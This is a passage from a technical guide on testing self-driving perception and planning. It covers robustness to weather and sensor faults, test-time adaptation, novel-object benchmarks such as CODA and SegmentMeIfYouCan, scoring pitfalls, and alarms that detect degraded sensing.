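| BEVFusion (both) | 68.45 | 66.13 | 62.84 | 54.10 | 64.42 |

In snow, the camera detector lost 86 per cent of its score and the lidar detector lost 6 per cent. In fog, they lost 21 and 26 per cent. The combined detector had the highest score in every condition, but it lost 8 per cent of its clean score in snow and 21 per cent in fog, which degraded both sensors.

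These losses also depend on the dataset. PointPillars, another lidar detector, lost 0.4 per cent of its score in artificial snow on nuScenes but 53 per cent on KITTI. Dong and colleagues suggest that the rain in the nuScenes training data prepared the detectors for bad weather. The scoring rules may also contribute. KITTI requires a box overlap of 0.7 for cars, while nuScenes matches boxes by the distance between their centres, so a slightly misplaced box lowers the score more on KITTI. The sensor may also matter, as Kong and colleagues found that detectors trained on dense 64-beam lidar, as in KITTI, were less robust to snow than those trained on the sparser nuScenes data.

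Darkness affects the cameras but not the lidar, which supplies its own light. With artificially darkened images, the camera model DETR3D kept 66 per cent of its NDS, and one version of BEVerse, another camera model, kept 13 per cent. BEVFusion scored 0.7138 with clean images and 0.6787 with dark ones. Its lidar-only version scored 0.6928, so using the dark images was worse than using no images.

None of these benchmarks corrupts radar data. Darkness has no effect on radar, and fog should weaken it very little because radar waves are much longer than a fog droplet is wide. But heavy rain can add false returns, and wet snow or ice on the sensor's cover can block the signal. A tester can measure these effects by placing a reflector at a fixed distance and comparing its radar returns in dry weather, in rain and with a dirty cover.

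### Sensor faults

Researchers simulate sensor faults by deleting, delaying or distorting the data. Xie and colleagues switch off two, four or five of the six cameras, or drop camera frames at random. Kong and colleagues remove lidar beams, as dust or insects on the sensor might, and add false points like those caused by another car's lidar.

One of the most damaging faults in Dong and colleagues' benchmark was a small error in the car's estimate of its own movement. Each sweep of the nuScenes lidar takes a twentieth of a second, during which a car at 48 km/h travels 67 centimetres, so software corrects the lidar points for this movement. When the researchers added random errors to the correction, CenterPoint fell from 59.28 to 11.02 mAP and BEVFusion from 68.45 to 27.57. Repeating one sensor's previous reading, which put the camera and lidar out of sync, reduced BEVFusion to 49.02.

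A fault that is harmless in one system can be serious in another. Small errors in camera-lidar alignment barely affected BEVFusion on nuScenes, but they more than halved the score of EPNet, another detector that combines the two sensors, on KITTI. Testers should therefore choose which faults to test based on the system's design.

BEVFusion, which combines cameras and lidar, depended far more on lidar in tests by Xie and colleagues, although developers often describe the two sensors as backups for each other. When all the cameras were blacked out, its score fell only from 68.5 to 62.5 mAP. Every combined model scored zero when all lidar points were removed, so the researchers kept the points in a 90-degree wedge in front of the car, and BEVFusion still scored only 7.9 mAP. A version trained on cameras alone scored 35.6, so the images contained much more information than the combined model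 could use without lidar. Because the wedge covers a quarter of the surroundings, the tester should also score that area separately from the rest.

### Newer results for planned paths

More recent work measures how corrupted images affect the planned path. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, applied artificial weather and noise to nuScenes images at the highest of five severity levels. The table gives the collision rate of the planned paths for five end-to-end models, in per cent, averaged over the next one, two and three seconds:

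| | Clean | Fog | Snow | Brightness | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 1.61 | 5.38 | 6.58 | 2.42 | 5.13 |
| UniAD | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| DistillDrive | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| CoIRL-AD | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

Snow increased the collision rate three- to sixfold. Fog more than tripled it for ST-P3 but hardly changed it for UniAD, so one model's results are a poor guide to another's. The lowest rates are based on very few events, since 0.07 per cent of about 6,000 frames is roughly four. These results are also open-loop, meaning they count planned paths that would have hit a recorded road user.

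### Recordings from real bad weather

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five camera detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from the BDD100K driving dataset. They then tested the detectors, without any adjustment, on 3,134 images from ACDC, a dataset recorded in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The score was average precision at a box overlap of 0.5. The table shows the percentage lost relative to clear BDD100K test images, for all five detectors and then by class for YOLO11m, which had the highest clear-weather score:

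| | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over classes, five detectors | 0–3% | 19–35% | 16–24% | 50–63% |
| YOLO11m: cars | 1% | 6% | 0% | 22% |
| YOLO11m: people | 10% | 24% | 10% | 35% |
| YOLO11m: trucks | 0% | 21% | 38% | 91% |
| YOLO11m: buses | 0% | 52% | 58% | 78% |

Night was the worst condition for every detector. YOLO11m found 55 per cent of the labelled people on clear days and 36 per cent at night. Testers comparing recall across conditions should keep the confidence cut-off chosen in clear weather, because that is what the car would use. They should separately check whether the confidence scores remain accurate in bad weather.

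The figures for large vehicles are based on little data. The night images contain 57 buses and 22 trucks, and YOLO11m found five of the trucks. If only cars and people were counted, its night-time loss would be about 27 per cent instead of 54.

Some of the zeros in the table represent improvements, because the formula used by Mahin and colleagues sets every gain to zero. For example, YOLO11m's score for buses rose from 0.62 on clear days to 0.69 in fog. Reporting the gain would be better, because fog is unlikely to make buses easier to detect. The rise may be due to chance, since there were only 23 buses, or the two sets of images may differ in more than weather.

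The datasets differ in more than the conditions they show, although Mahin and colleagues write that their design isolates the effect of those conditions. Dong and colleagues had already warned that bad-weather datasets usually come from different cities, vehicles and sensors than clear-weather ones. The clear BDD100K test images contain about 11 labelled cars each, compared with four or five in the ACDC images. Less crowded scenes are probably easier, which could hide part of the loss from fog.

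The study lacks a clear-weather test with the same camera on the same streets as the ACDC images. Suppose a detector scores 0.68 on the original clear images, while on the new streets it scores 0.75 in clear weather and 0.69 in fog. Fog has lowered its score by 8 per cent, from 0.75 to 0.69, but comparing 0.69 with the original 0.68 would suggest that fog does no harm.

### Missing and misplaced labels

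Artificial corruption has the advantage that the labels come from the clean recording. When Kong and colleagues delete lidar points from dark-coloured vehicles, they keep the bounding boxes because the vehicles would still be there. A detector that fails to find one of these vehicles is therefore correctly scored as missing it.

In real fog, annotators can label only what they or their sensors can see. Suppose fog hides 30 of 100 pedestrians from the annotators. If the detector finds 50 of the other 70 and none of the hidden ones, its recall appears to be 71 per cent, although it is really 50 per cent. Missing labels can also make the detector look worse than it is, because a pedestrian it finds but the annotators missed counts as a false positive.

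Missing labels are hard to spot afterwards. The ACDC images in Mahin and colleagues' test include 401 labelled trucks in 490 fog images but only 22 in 487 night images. The counts alone don't show whether the night drives used roads with few trucks or some trucks were too dark to label.

Errors in a label's position matter too, especially for small objects. If a pedestrian's box is 60 centimetres wide and the label is 20 centimetres too far to one side, a perfect detection overlaps it by only 50 per cent (40 centimetres shared out of 80 covered). If a match requires 50 per cent overlap, a slightly larger error turns a correct detection into a false positive and a miss. Poor timing can cause such errors, since a car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second.

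The tester therefore needs a record of where the road users were that doesn't depend on the sensors under test. On a track, this can come from satellite positioning on the dummy or target car. On public roads, annotators can use frames from just before or after, when the object was closer and easier to see, and mark any stretch where its position remains uncertain.

### Comparing artificial and real losses

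Dong and colleagues report that detectors perform consistently on their artificial weather and on real bad-weather data. If that holds generally, testers could replace many expensive drives with artificial weather. The camera results from the other studies only partly agree. Fog did little harm in either setting. DETR3D lost 7 per cent of its NDS in artificial fog, and the five detectors on ACDC lost 0 to 3 per cent in real fog. But DETR3D lost 55 per cent in artificial snow and 34 per cent in artificial darkness, while on real recordings night did far more harm than snow.

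The artificial results could lead a developer to work on snow first when night is the bigger problem. But the studies used different detectors, scores and streets, so their results do not prove that the artificial snow is too harsh or the artificial darkness too mild.

Realistic-looking images are not enough to establish how much performance a model will lose. Xie and colleagues compare the distribution of pixel values as one check on realism, but this can reveal little about performance losses. In their results, motion blur hardly changed the distribution but lowered DETR3D's NDS by 37 per cent.

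To test artificial fog directly, the tester records the same car on the same route on a clear day and in real fog. They measure the visibility, add artificial fog of matching density to the clear recordings, and run several detectors on the clear, artificial-fog and real-fog recordings. The drops in detection performance from clear conditions should agree between artificial and real fog for each object class and distance, and the detectors should rank in the same order in both. If only the ranking agrees, the artificial test can help developers choose between versions, but it can't support a claim about how well the car detects people in fog. If the tester adjusts the artificial fog, they should use different drives from those in the final comparison.

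### Changing several conditions at once

Bad conditions often occur together, but most corruption benchmarks apply them one at a time. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* tests combinations in closed loop, in a simulator that rebuilds scenes from recorded drives. It varies five factors: countryside or city, season, weather, day or night, and whether the other road users are cars or animals. The researchers trained each model under known conditions, then tested it with one, two or three factors changed. Each run lasted up to 200 steps, a little under seven seconds, and the car succeeded if it reached the end without colliding, leaving its lane or failing in a similar way.

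| Factors changed | Average loss |
|---|---|
| dry to rain | 7% |
| countryside to city | 31% |
| day to night | 31% |
| countryside to city, day to night | 29% |
| autumn to summer, day to night | 69% |
| spring to summer, day to night | 81% |
| countryside to city, dry to rain, cars to animals | 22% |
| countryside to city, spring to summer, day to night | 73% |
| spring to summer, day to night, cars to animals | 83% |

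The most harmful combinations paired a change of season with a change from day to night. Losses from single factors did not predict the combined result. The city and night each reduced the car's performance by about 31 per cent on their own. If they had acted independently, the combined loss would have been about 52 per cent (1 − 0.69 × 0.69), but the measured loss was 29 per cent, slightly less than for either alone. The researchers suggest that street lighting makes some edges visible again.

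Differences in roads and training data may also explain the results. Because the simulator uses recorded drives, changing the season or time of day also changes the recording, and the new road may be easier or harder. Performance fell 85 per cent with a change from autumn to spring alone, more than with any combination in the table, but the study's autumn model had learned from a single recorded drive, while others had learned from five or fourteen. To measure the effect of season, a tester would need the same roads and equal amounts of training data.

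Models built on large pretrained image networks succeeded much more often than a small model trained from scratch. The small model succeeded in 63, 56 and 49 per cent of runs with one, two and three changes. A model using image features from BLIP-2, a large pretrained model for images and text, succeeded in 89, 88 and 90 per cent. But each decision with BLIP-2 took about 2.4 seconds, during which a car at 48 km/h travels 31 metres. With features from DINO, a faster image network, the average success rate was 84 per cent and each decision took about 40 milliseconds. Test reports should therefore give the decision time alongside the robustness score.

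### When the system adapts during the test

Some systems adjust their own parameters as they drive, a technique called test-time adaptation. Because the parameters change during a test, the tester is evaluating the starting parameters together with the rule for changing them, and has to fix both before the test.

The method developed by Fang and colleagues uses two signals that need no labels. One is how undecided the perception outputs are, and the other is the distance between where the model had predicted the car would be and where the car actually went. After each frame, the method changes a small group of parameters to reduce both. It keeps them close to a running average of their recent values and cancels any change that doesn't improve the second signal. On average it updates about 0.01 per cent of the parameters. (The paper states 0.11 per cent, but its own parameter counts give a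 tenth of that.)

Under severe noise, adaptation lowered UniAD's collision rate from 0.95 to 0.72 per cent, compared with 0.29 per cent on clean images. Adaptation thus recovered about a third of the performance lost to noise. The average recovery across six models was 30 per cent.

The settings of the update rule must stay the same for every condition, as they did in this study. If the tester chooses a different learning rate for fog after seeing the fog results, the test data has become training data. The rule may use only information the car would have at that moment, not later frames.

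The tester must also set the order of the drives and decide when the parameters reset. In the nuScenes tests, the parameters carried over from frame to frame and reset at the start of each 20-second drive. Recovery generally grew during a drive, so the system was less adapted when a pedestrian appeared in the first second than in the fifteenth. Tests with such frequent resets also cannot detect errors that build up over an hour, so a car that will adapt for an hour on the road needs hour-long tests.

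The choice of main score matters just as much, and if the claim is about safety, that score should be collisions from the start. One version of the method, which used only the car's predicted and actual positions, removed 20 per cent of the error that noise had added to UniAD's planned path. Yet collisions did not fall. The collision rate rose from 0.95 to 0.99 per cent, a difference of two or three frames in 6,000, which is too small to show that adaptation did harm.

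Open-loop tests may overstate how well this method works. In nuScenes, the car's actual position comes from a human driver who could see the road clearly, since the researchers added the noise afterwards. On the road, the car's position would result from the model's own plan. If the car accurately followed a bad plan, its position would match the prediction and the plan would appear correct. Fang and colleagues illustrate one closed-loop encounter, in which UniAD was sideswiped without adaptation and finished the route with it, but a single encounter can't show how often adaptation would help.

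Adaptation also takes an average of 47 milliseconds per frame for UniAD. If the car has to wait for it before braking, the stopping distance at 48 km/h increases by 0.6 metres. After the last drive in bad weather, the tester should run the clear-weather baseline again without resetting the parameters.

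## Testing with objects the system was not trained on

After bad weather and sensor faults, the tester turns to novel objects, such as a sofa, a loose tyre or a deer on the road. Three questions then need separate answers: whether the system detects that something is there, whether it flags the object as unfamiliar, and whether the car drives safely around it. These invented results show how the answers can differ:

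| Object | Detected | Flagged as unfamiliar | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofa | yes, as a car | no | stopped in time |
| Loose tyre | no | no | hit it |
| Plastic bag | yes | yes | made an emergency stop |
| Deer | yes | yes | braked too late |

The car handled the sofa safely, although the system misidentified it. The system detected and flagged the plastic bag, but a following car could have hit the test car from behind.

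### How a fixed list of classes fails

Most detectors can output only the classes on a fixed list. They often miss other objects because annotators draw boxes around only the listed classes, and training treats everything else as background. If a training image contains an unlabelled wheelbarrow, every box the detector places on it counts as an error, so the detector learns to ignore wheelbarrows. *CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a dataset of unusual road objects, describes this as the usual treatment of unknown objects.

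The detector can also give the object a wrong class with high confidence. Many detectors turn a raw score for each class into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of a class = e^(its score) / Σ e^(score of each class).

Suppose an unfamiliar animal gets a score of 5 for person, 2 for car and 1 for bicycle. The probability of "person" is then 148.4 / 158.5, or 94 per cent, which means only that "person" fits much better than the other two. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a tiger that a network confidently labelled as a person. A predictor would then forecast the tiger's movement as if it were a pedestrian.

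Segmentation networks assign a class to every pixel, so they may also fail by labelling a grey box on asphalt as "road". A planner that relies on this output would treat the box as free space.

### Detecting objects outside the list

Anomaly segmentation gives every pixel a score for how unfamiliar it is. The simplest score is 1 minus the highest class probability, but that is only 0.06 for the animal in the example above. Some methods redraw the image from the predicted classes and compare the result with the original. If the network labels a tiger "person", the redrawn image shows a person there, and the difference reveals the error. In outlier training, developers train the network on objects from other datasets so that it gives no class a high probability for them.

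Newer methods also use models pretrained on images and text. He, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation*, combine three measures of how well a pixel fits each known class: the network's confidence, its similarity to a learned text description, and the similarity between the whole image and that description according to CLIP, one of these pretrained models. The anomaly score is

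1 − max (0.7 × confidence + 0.2 × text similarity + 0.1 × image similarity),

where the maximum is over the known classes. If the two similarities for "person" are 0.3 and 0.2, the animal's score rises from 0.06 to 0.26. The confident mistake still has the most influence, because confidence has the largest weight.

Open-set detection keeps the bounding boxes but adds an "unknown" class. Separating unknown objects from background is difficult, and ORE, the open-set detector that Li and colleagues tested, needed extra labelled data to do it. When predicted boxes had to overlap the true ones by 50 per cent, ORE found 16.4 per cent of CODA's unusual objects, regardless of the class it assigned, but it labelled only 7.6 per cent of the novel ones "unknown".

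Class-free obstacle detection finds obstacles without identifying them. *Lost and Found* (Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues, 2016) compares how well a roughly horizontal surface (free road) and a steep surface (an obstacle) explain each small patch of a stereo image pair. The method marks a patch as an obstacle if the steep surface explains the two camera views sufficiently better. It detected objects just 5 centimetres high from 20 metres away. Occupancy detection applies a similar idea by dividing three-dimensional space into cubes and predicting which are filled. Any filled cube in the car's path can then count as an obstacle, whatever its class, though a system using 20-centimetre cubes may miss a 5-centimetre plank.

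Vassilev and colleagues write that the only known remedy for failures on novel objects is training data for every possible road condition. That seems too strong for solid objects, since a system can use geometry to detect a pallet without having been trained on pallets. But it cannot use geometry alone to distinguish a plastic bag from a rock of the same size, or to detect flat hazards such as broken glass. Pinggera and colleagues excluded objects lower than 5 centimetres from their results.

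### How researchers built the test sets

Pinggera and colleagues recorded the Lost and Found dataset by driving towards objects lying on the road, such as pallets and a football. It has 112 stereo sequences with 37 kinds of object, and every tenth frame is labelled, 2,104 in all. Only nine of the objects in the test set were absent from the training set. Even if a system detected all nine, its true miss rate for such objects could be as high as 28 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The streets also resemble those in Cityscapes, a dataset that many of these networks train on. The 2020 paper *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* therefore added scenes with other road surfaces.

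For Fishyscapes (2019), Blum and colleagues pasted dogs, sofas, aeroplanes and other objects into Cityscapes images, adjusting the colours and sometimes adding artificial fog. A network might detect the editing instead of the object, so they also included real images from Lost and Found. They left out those in which the "hazard" was a child or a bicycle, because both are familiar from Cityscapes. A tester can check whether a network is reacting to the editing by pasting in familiar cars the same way. If the network flags them as unfamiliar too, it probably is.

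Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021), in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, built separate test sets for unfamiliar objects and for obstacles. RoadAnomaly21 has 100 images from the web with 26 kinds of object outside the Cityscapes classes, which can appear anywhere in the scene. RoadObstacle21 has 327 images, some showing night or snow, with 31 kinds of object, all on the road. The task there is to find any obstacle, familiar or not. Chan and colleagues warn that their benchmark cannot certify that a system is fit for real roads.

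CODA, from 2022, collects unusual objects from existing recordings. For its largest part, a program grouped lidar points into objects, then removed buildings, vegetation and anything that a trained detector recognised as a common class. This left about 100,000 scenes, from which people picked 1,057. Smaller selections from KITTI and nuScenes brought the total to 1,500 scenes with 5,937 labelled objects.

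The highest average recall on CODA was 12.8 per cent, compared with 40.4 per cent for the same detector on ordinary driving images. Average recall is a mean over several required overlaps, most of them strict, but a rough position is often enough for braking. At a required overlap of 50 per cent, the detector found 23.2 per cent of CODA's objects. The selection program had also removed objects that a detector recognised, so CODA has an unusually high share of objects that detectors miss. A recall of 12.8 per cent therefore does not mean that a car would miss 87 per cent of the unusual objects it meets.

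Recall also ignores false alarms. Li and colleagues could hardly have counted them, because CODA labels only the unusual objects and a correct box on an ordinary car would have been marked as an error. But a detector can raise its recall by outputting more boxes. With a limit of ten boxes per image, the 12.8 per cent recall fell to 4.8 per cent.

Later datasets cover some of the gaps. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) introduces ComsAmy, which has more varied weather and busier scenes. Fewer datasets are available for testing lidar systems. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) analyses five image datasets for anomaly segmentation but only one 3D dataset, *Spotting the Unexpected*.

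### Why pixel scores mislead

Consider a camera whose images are 2,000 pixels wide and cover 50 degrees. Its focal length in pixels is

(2,000 / 2) / tan 25° ≈ 2,145.

A box 30 centimetres wide at a distance of 100 metres therefore has a width of

2,145 × 0.3 / 100 ≈ 6.4 pixels.

The box would span 6.9 pixels in an image from the Lost and Found camera, which has a focal length of 2,300 pixels. On a dry motorway at 110 km/h, a comfortable stop with a one-second reaction takes about 95 metres, so the car needs to detect the box at about this distance.

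If the box is as tall as it is wide, it covers about 41 pixels. Suppose a test contains nine such boxes and one nearby sofa that covers 40,000 pixels. A system that finds only the sofa has found 99 per cent of the unfamiliar pixels but only 10 per cent of the objects. Measuring the false-alarm rate at 95 per cent pixel recall does not guard against this, because the system can reach that recall without finding any of the boxes.

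The usual pixel score is average precision, calculated over pixels instead of objects. (AUROC is even more lenient when unfamiliar pixels are rare.) Chan and colleagues add a score for connected regions. A labelled region counts as found if its overlap with the prediction exceeds a threshold, and a predicted region counts as false if too little of it lies on labelled objects. The score is

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FN + FP),

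averaged over thresholds from 25 to 75 per cent. One prediction that covers two neighbouring objects can still count as finding both, since the car has to avoid both anyway.

The best method in the 2021 comparison had a pixel score of 85.1 on RoadObstacle21. Even at the lowest threshold, it missed 136 of the 388 obstacles and marked 151 false regions. At 95 per cent recall, its false alarms covered almost three times as much area as the obstacle pixels it found, although it wrongly flagged only 0.8 per cent of road pixels. This is because clear road covers 39 per cent of the image area and obstacles cover only 0.12 per cent.

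Region scores can also fail to count correct detections of small objects. The benchmark's default procedure for RoadObstacle21 discards predicted regions smaller than 50 pixels, so it would delete a perfect detection of the 41-pixel box. Overlap is also very sensitive to small position errors at this size. A six-by-six-pixel prediction that is one pixel off in both directions overlaps its target by only 53 per cent.

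For a score more relevant to braking, the tester measures the distance at which the system first detects each object and keeps detecting it. As in the baseline, the tester compares this distance with the stopping distance for each approach. This measurement requires video. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) also treats the task as a video task, because an object detected in one frame is likely to appear in the next.

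### Recent results

He and colleagues report both kinds of score for their method, VL-Anomaly, and for older ones:

| | RoadAnomaly21, pixels | RoadAnomaly21, regions | RoadObstacle21, pixels | RoadObstacle21, regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximised entropy | 85.5 | 28.7 | 85.1 | 48.5 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 88.7 | 48.6 | 93.3 | 69.8 |
| VL-Anomaly | 95.1 | 48.7 | 91.0 | 70.1 |

VL-Anomaly builds on Mask2Anomaly. On RoadAnomaly21, it raised the pixel score by 6.4 points but the region score by only 0.1, so it marked objects more accurately but found hardly any more of them. On RoadObstacle21, its pixel score fell while its region score rose slightly. VL-Anomaly processes 6.7 images per second, so a car at 110 km/h travels 4.6 metres between images.

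Scores from different papers are hard to compare. VL-Anomaly gets a pixel score of 69.5 on the Lost and Found part of Fishyscapes in the paper by He and colleagues, which lists 47.1 for an older method, DenseHybrid. But *OoDDINO* (2025) lists DenseHybrid at 69.8 on what appears to be the same benchmark, and VL-Anomaly would show no improvement over that score. The most likely reason the two DenseHybrid scores differ is that one comes from the 100 public images and the other from the 275 hidden ones.

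*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a pixel score of 92.8 on the RoadAnomaly21 task without retraining the segmentation network, but found that methods with outlier training still gave the best results overall.

### Waymo's long-tail drives

None of these image tests shows what a car would do. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a Waymo dataset for scoring planned paths in rare situations. It has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of driving, automatic filters kept about 0.1 per cent, and people then kept 30 per cent of that, or about 0.03 per cent of the total.

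The segments fall into eleven groups. One contains animals, furniture, debris and flooded roads, and another contains construction zones. Flooded roads and construction zones have also led to recalls. Other groups contain familiar objects in difficult situations, such as a driver cutting in, so a "long-tail" segment does not necessarily contain a novel object. Most of the filters depend on labels from Waymo's perception software. An object that the software missed is therefore less likely to be in the dataset, unless a person or a separate search with Google's Gemini model found it.

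For each test moment, trained raters give three possible paths between 0 and 10 points. A system's plan earns the points of a nearby path, reduced by its distance from that path:

score = rating × 0.1^max(*d* − 1, 0).

Here *d* is the error divided by the permitted error, either along the road or across it, whichever is worse. The benchmark scores the plan at 3 and 5 seconds, each time using the best match among the three paths, and averages the two scores. No plan scores less than 4.

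These tolerances are wide for a test of collision avoidance. At 48 km/h, a plan can be 4 metres too far along the road at 3 seconds, and 7.2 metres too far at 5 seconds, without losing a point. If the best path is rated 10 and stops 3 metres short of a sofa, a plan that goes 3.5 metres further hits the sofa and still scores 10. The test is also open-loop.

Submissions in 2025 scored between 7.54 and 7.99. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) lists two later methods that scored 7.84 and 7.86. The total is the mean of eleven group scores, so a system that scored the minimum of 4 in the debris group and 8.2 in each of the other ten would total 7.82, close to both methods. Readers interested in novel objects therefore need the debris group's score as well.

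### When an object stops being novel

An object is novel only relative to particular training data. CODA treats traffic cones and barriers as novel, and they make up most of its labelled objects. But nuScenes labels both, so they are familiar to a detector trained on nuScenes. CODA also takes 134 of its scenes from nuScenes, and some of those images may be in that detector's training set. In CODA's comparison, the detectors trained on BDD100K, which had the most classes, found the most novel objects.

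Outlier training can have the same effect. He and colleagues trained their network with objects from COCO, a general image dataset that includes dogs, horses and sofas. Fishyscapes pastes the same kinds of object into its test images. The network may therefore have already learned to flag dogs during training.

Large pretrained models make it harder to establish that an object is new to the system. CLIP's training data and RoadAnomaly21's images both came from the web, so CLIP's training data may include some of the test images. Even if it doesn't, it almost certainly includes other pictures of zebras and sofas. A good result can still be useful, because the car will have the same pretrained model on the road. But the tester can claim only that the system detects objects absent from its driving labels, since those objects may have appeared in its other training data.

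Tuning is another source of leakage. He and colleagues tuned the weights (0.7, 0.2 and 0.1) by hand, using several datasets. If those datasets included images from the final comparison, the scores would be too high, even though the network never trained on those images.

### Keeping a held-out set

Blum and colleagues explain that a public set of novel objects soon stops being a useful test, because once developers know the objects, a high score could come from training on them rather than from a general ability to recognise the unfamiliar. They keep most of their benchmark's labels hidden and have developers submit a program instead of a list of answers. They also designed one part of the benchmark to receive new objects from the web every three months, so that they could run old programs on objects published after submission.

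A company can do something similar with its own tests. The tester records every dataset that went into the system, including the data behind pretrained parts, and searches them for names and pictures of the planned test objects. If the pretraining data is secret, the tester can build objects unlikely to exist elsewhere, for example by bolting household items together, and photograph them after the model's training ended. The tester should keep whole kinds of object out of the training data, because a blue sofa is not very new to a system trained on red ones.

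The developer should receive only total scores from the held-out set, and only a few times. If engineers need to examine a failure in order to fix it, that object moves to a separate set for checking repairs, and a new object replaces it in the held-out set.

### Real objects on a track

A track test can answer all three questions in one run. The sensors receive real reflections, the brakes act on a real road, and the tester knows exactly where the object is. Simulation is cheaper, but it needs an accurate model of each novel object's shape and material. Vassilev and colleagues tested stop signs rather than novel objects, mostly in simulation, and compared their findings with a real test vehicle only qualitatively.

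The tester should repeat each approach with a familiar object of similar size, with an empty road, and with something harmless, such as a thin board that the car can safely drive over. If the car hits both the novel object and the familiar one, novelty is probably not the cause. The runs with an empty road and a harmless object show whether the car also brakes unnecessarily. For each run, the tester should record the distance at first detection, the class the system assigned, any unfamiliarity alarm, when the car braked, and the remaining gap or the speed at impact.

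The main limit is the number of kinds of object tested. If the system were tested on 30 kinds and failed on none, its failure rate would be below about 10 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, but only if those kinds were a random sample of what turns up on roads, which they are not. Driving at the same tyre 50 times does not help, because it is still one kind of object.

Safety also limits which objects testers can use. They often need soft replicas, and a foam tyre may reflect radar quite differently from a real one. They can't put a live deer in front of a car, and a dummy on a rail won't turn back halfway as a deer might. The track is also unusually clean, so an object stands out more there than on a patched road covered in leaves and shadows.

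## Testing whether the system notices that it cannot see well

A detector in thick fog may output no bounding boxes, which is also the correct output on an empty road. A planner that receives only the boxes gets the same input in both cases and may keep driving at full speed. A system with degradation detection should identify when its sensing has become unreliable, then slow down, stop or alert the driver. Testers have to measure how well this detection separates bad input from good, and whether it happens early enough to avoid a crash.

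### How the alarm works

The simplest alarms check the sensors directly. Software can flag a camera image that is almost entirely white, has lost its sharp edges or is identical to the previous one. It can also flag a lidar that receives far fewer echoes than usual from the road surface. If the car has several kinds of sensor, the software can compare their outputs. An object that appears in the lidar data but not in the camera detections suggests a problem with the camera. These checks take little computation, but they are crude and can raise false alarms. For example, a white lorry close ahead can fill an image almost as completely as glare does.

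The detector's confidence is another possible signal, since it often falls when images get worse. But the detector assigns confidence only to individual detections, so when fog hides every car, there may be no low-confidence boxes to set off an alarm.

Newer methods use the detector's internal features, the numbers its network computes from an image before it outputs boxes. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, add a small network that compresses features from several layers into one vector. In training, they damage clean images with blur, noise, compression and similar effects. The network learns to give similar vectors to different scenes with the same damage, and different vectors to images with different damage. The vector therefore depends much more on image quality than on what the image shows.

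A running average of the vectors from clean images serves as a reference point. With **z** as the vector for a new image and **μ** as the reference, both scaled to length 1,

degradation score = 1 − **z** · **μ**.

An image scores 0 if its vector matches the reference and 1 if its vector is perpendicular to the reference. The developer sets the alarm threshold using only clean images. For a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the threshold is the score that 1 per cent of clean images exceed. A different camera may need a new threshold.

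### Results on damaged images and in real weather

Becker and colleagues tested the method on COCO images with 19 kinds of artificial corruption at five severity levels. The training damage came from a different set of effects. These are AUROC scores in per cent, where 50 is no better than guessing:

| Signal | Mildest level | Severest level |
|---|---|---|
| Image entropy (variety of grey levels) | 54.6 | 59.7 |
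| BRISQUE, a standard image-quality score | 74.7 | 82.5 |
| Detector confidence (best version at the severest level) | 52.9 | 77.7 |
| Distance to clean images, ordinary detector features | 63.6 | 80.4 |
| Classifier trained on clean and damaged images | 85.4 | 90.2 |
| Distance to clean images, trained features | 88.6 | 97.1 |

The classifier used the same detector features as the full method and was trained on the same kinds of image damage. It far outperformed ordinary features at the mildest level, so most of the gain there came from training on damaged images. The way the full method arranges its vectors added 3 points at the mildest level and 7 at the most severe. The full method also worked on the KITTI driving dataset without further training, with scores from 94.2 to 98.5.

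These averages hide some large gaps. In a separate test of single effects, the alarm scored about 50 on artificially darkened images at the first four severity levels and 98 at the fifth, so it was useless until the image was very dark.

The results in real weather were also lower. Becker and colleagues compared clear and bad-weather images from three driving datasets, first with the original training and then with artificial weather added to it:

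| Dataset and weather | Original training | With artificial weather |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing Through Fog, dense fog | 77.4 | 81.5 |
| Seeing Through Fog, heavy snow | 68.9 | 71.9 |
| Seeing Through Fog, heavy rain | 78.8 | 86.7 |
| BDD100K, heavy rain | 65.0 | 88.5 |
| DSERT-RoLL, dense fog | 91.0 | 97.3 |
| DSERT-RoLL, heavy snow | 85.3 | 95.3 |
| DSERT-RoLL, heavy rain | 64.2 | 81.3 |
| DSERT-RoLL, light snow | 51.3 | 81.0 |

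With the original training, the alarm scored about 99 on artificial fog at every severity level, but 77 and 91 on real dense fog. A tester who used only artificial fog would have greatly overestimated how well the alarm works. Even the real-weather scores are probably higher than the alarm would get in ordinary driving, because the researchers removed rain images in which the weather was hard to see.

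An alarm for bad images may also go off when the detector still works well enough in fog, or fail to go off when the detector misses a pedestrian in perfect light. Across 120 combinations of damage and severity, the kinds of damage that the alarm separated best also tended to lower detection scores most, with a rank correlation of 0.85. That comparison uses averages over whole sets of images, so it cannot show whether the alarm goes off in the frames where the detector misses someone. To test this, the tester can count every frame with an undetected road user inside the stopping distance as a positive case, in which the alarm should go off.

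### An alarm based on movement

*Forecasting the Past*, the study that removed certain manoeuvres from the training data, monitors the predictor instead of the camera. The car cannot calculate a prediction's error until the predicted time has passed, but it has already observed the last few seconds. The researchers therefore trained an extra output network to forecast the second half of the observed path from the first half, without changing the predictor.

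The alarm score is the length of the forecast error's gradient at the extra network's last layer. This gradient measures how strongly the error would respond to small changes in that layer's internal values. A large score means that those values would have to change a lot to fit the observed movement, which suggests that the movement is unfamiliar.

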